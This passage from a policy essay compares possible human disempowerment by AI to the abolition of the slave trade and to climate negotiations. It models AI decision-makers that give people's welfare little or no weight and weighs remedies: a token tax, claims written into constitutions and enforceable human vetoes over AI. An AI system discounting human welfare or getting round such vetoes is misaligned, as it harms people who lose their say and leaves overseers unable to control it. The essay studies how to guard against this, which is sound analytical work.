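The case is an imperfect test because enslaved people could revolt, which gave them some leverage. They had ended slavery in Haiti by force, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–1832 frightened British politicians shortly before they voted for emancipation. But captives on ships off West Africa had no leverage, and the navy still spent decades trying to free them.

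The campaign against the slave trade therefore shows that powerful states sometimes make large sacrifices for people without leverage. It also suggests that a lot has to go right for this to happen. A committed minority inside the powerful state had leverage over its government and its own reason to care, and success still took sixty years. Slavers shipped about two million more people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850.

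### Decision-makers whom the damage does not reach

Neither Sunstein nor Kaufmann and Pape wrote about AI in these works, so what follows is an inference from their cases and from the earlier model. In that model, the powerful suffered 1 of the 10 units of damage themselves, and prevention was proportional to the weighted sum of damages, $W$. Now suppose AI systems make the decisions, all 10 units fall on people, and the systems give people's losses a welfare weight of $w$. Then

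$$W = 10w.$$

If the cost parameter $c$ is 10, equal weights lead to full prevention, and the fraction prevented is simply $w$.

| Who decides | Weighted sum $W$ | Share of full prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful people, as in the original climate example | 1.6 | 16% |
| Powerful people who weight all others at 0.05 | 1.45 | 14.5% |
| AI systems that weight people at 0.05 | 0.5 | 5% |
| AI systems that weight people at 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
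| AI systems that weight people at zero | 0 | None |
| AI systems that weight people at 1 | 10 | 100% |

If decision-makers give other people's welfare a weight of 0.05, removing their own stake takes away about two-thirds of the protection. At a weight of zero, decision-makers with no stake would prevent none of the damage, while those with a stake would still prevent 10% of it for their own sake.

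Concern for others also matters more when those in power have no stake of their own in preventing the damage. Doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles prevention by the AI systems, from 5% to 10%. The same change raises prevention by powerful people only from 14.5% to 19%. If the AI systems gained 1 from the harmful activity, for instance by building on farmland, they would prevent none of the damage unless the weight were above 0.1.

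Zero stake is an extreme case. For now, AI companies belong to people who need clean water and have children, and AI systems need human technicians, electricity and a supply of chips, so a disaster that ruined the human economy would harm both the owners and the systems. The model's lower rows describe a later economy in which machines maintain themselves and few people have any say.

### What makes the AI case worse

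Climate victims get some protection without having to negotiate for it, because the powerful have the same biological needs and heat and floods reach them too. Machines don't need food, fresh air or a habitable coast, so a decision could harm every human without harming the machines.

AI could also replace people at work faster than climate politics moves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that training a person takes years, while anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety rules for people and pay their social security contributions, while few such rules apply to AI. These differences make replacement quicker and cheaper. If people lost most of their leverage within ten or fifteen years, a negotiation as long as the one over the loss and damage fund would end long after they could bargain effectively.

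Delay may also be harder to correct with AI than with climate change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that people can't learn from a mistake that permanently ends their control, so they have to prevent it. Climate policy has had more room for error. Governments that did too little in the 1990s can still reduce warming now, although they can't restore melted ice sheets.

The most important difference may be that if nearly everyone loses leverage at once, no powerful group of humans would be left to help. The small islands had the EU, enslaved Africans had the Dissenters, and people in Vanuatu benefit from what Dutch claimants won in Dutch courts. In each case, somebody inside the powerful society had leverage and chose to use it. In an AI-run economy, people would need allies among the AI systems or the few humans who still controlled them.

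### What makes it better

Most adults today can still withhold their labor, many can vote, and some own shares or land, while people who will be born in 2100 have no such power. A Bangladeshi garment worker has much less power than an American shareholder, but she can join a union, and her government can still set terms for foreign companies that want to sell there. Today's adults can therefore act on their own behalf before they lose that power. Pensioners show that votes can protect people who no longer work, at least while the state still depends on people who do.

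Full disempowerment would also take influence from most of the people who now make the decisions, including senators, judges and company directors, so they have a larger personal stake in AI than in climate change. In this respect AI looks more like ozone depletion, but the incentive for a country to act alone looks more like it did under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, whereas a country that slowed its use of AI alone might fall behind its rivals and still end up in a world they had shaped.

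AI production is concentrated in a few countries, so Magraw's objection about the breadth of climate change applies less to making AI than to using it. Governments could regulate a small number of developers and chip makers more easily than every car, farm and steelworks.

People also design AI systems, so they can try to build concern for humans into them. Developers choose what to train a new system to do, whereas campaigners spent decades trying to get American voters to give more weight to Bangladesh. If developers succeeded in training a system to weight everyone equally, the model would predict far better protection than powerful people have ever offered.

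Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because competition between companies could still push people aside. It also matters whose welfare the system would serve. If an AI system copied the priorities that American laws imply, it would value a foreign life at 1/200 of an American one. Poor people abroad would then be no better off than under the present decision-makers.

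### Claims that people secure early

The constitutional promises behind *Neubauer* and *Held* suggest that people should secure their claims while they still have leverage. *Position* similarly argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

Even a written claim can be weaker than it looks. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money. The state's supreme court allowed this because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments. People who want a secure income from AI would need to protect the payment itself or own shares directly.

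Early claims can also become unfair as circumstances change. The UNFCCC's 1992 list of paying countries, for example, still omits rich Gulf states. A claim on today's AI companies might similarly miss the companies that earn the profits in 2040. A constitutional share of all income from capital would be more durable than a tax on named companies or a particular technology, though investors would resist it more.

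### Automatic funding and the token tax

The loss and damage fund shows the weakness of relying on voluntary contributions. A compulsory rule like the one in the 1991 insurance pool would raise money whenever people used AI, without new pledges.

*Position* proposes such a rule. AI systems process text in small units called *tokens*, often parts of words, and companies usually charge business customers by the token. A *token tax* would add a percentage to that bill. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged customers $1 million for tokens would owe $100,000. It would pay the tax to the country where the customer is, not the one where its computers are. Malawi could therefore collect some revenue without having an AI industry or relying on a donor.

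The main reason for a new tax is that taxes on work would raise less as machines replaced workers. The paper cites a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ reflects how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and owners of capital receive 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output. If the owners' share rises to 90%, the limit falls below 10%.

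The tax would be hard to enforce. A company could report fewer tokens than it used, so the owners of the data centres would check its figures. If they couldn't, the tax office would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the model. *Position* acknowledges that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. Companies that run freely available models on their own computers could escape the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips.

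Some of its choices also weaken the tax as a replacement for taxes on work. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would then seemingly pay nothing, even though replacing workers shrinks the tax base. The paper bases the tax on tokens rather than computing power because the number of tokens stays the same when a model becomes more efficient. But it defines the tax as a percentage of the price, so if competition halves the price of a token, the revenue per token also halves.

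*Position* responds to objections that the tax would hold back innovation and need an expensive bureaucracy. It says governments could exempt small companies and wait until AI profits are very large. Waiting conflicts with the paper's advice to act early, unless governments pass the law now and set a profit level at which the tax takes effect. The 1991 pool had a similar trigger.

The hardest objection to answer is that the United States or China could block the tax. Canada dropped its digital tax under American pressure. *Position* recommends that groups of countries act together, and points to the EU, which passed strict laws on data and AI despite American opposition. This would help poor countries only if the group admitted them. Even then, the money would go to governments rather than to people, and a government that depended on it could come to resemble an oil state. A rule requiring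 governments to pay part of the revenue directly to residents would reduce that risk for as long as courts enforced it.

### Vetoes that someone can enforce

Money does not give people control, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to preserve human influence. Governments could measure how much influence people are losing, require human approval for critical decisions, and limit what AI systems may own. Measurement would be the easiest to introduce, but governments would probably ignore the results, as they have ignored many climate reports, if nobody had to act on them.

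A right of approval is stronger, but Vanuatu's veto at COP31 and the Israeli commissioner's power to delay bills show that it can have little effect. For a human veto over AI to work, the people holding it would have to control something the system needs, such as its electricity, its chips or its legal right to trade, and be hard for their opponents to replace. The Montreal Protocol threatened trade sanctions, which gave countries a strong reason to comply. A similar treaty on AI could cut off chips to companies that removed human approval, if the countries that make the chips were willing to enforce it.

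Such a veto slows decisions down, so people could die if the decision is about a hospital or a power cut, and a tired official may approve whatever the machine recommends. Its effect also depends on who holds it. Oil exporters have the same right as the islands under the UNFCCC's consensus rule and have used it to block stronger climate agreements. AI companies could do the same if they controlled the officials who had to approve their decisions. A veto that required agreement from several bodies with separate voters and budgets would be harder to control, but it would also be slower, which would give competitors without such a rule a larger advantage.
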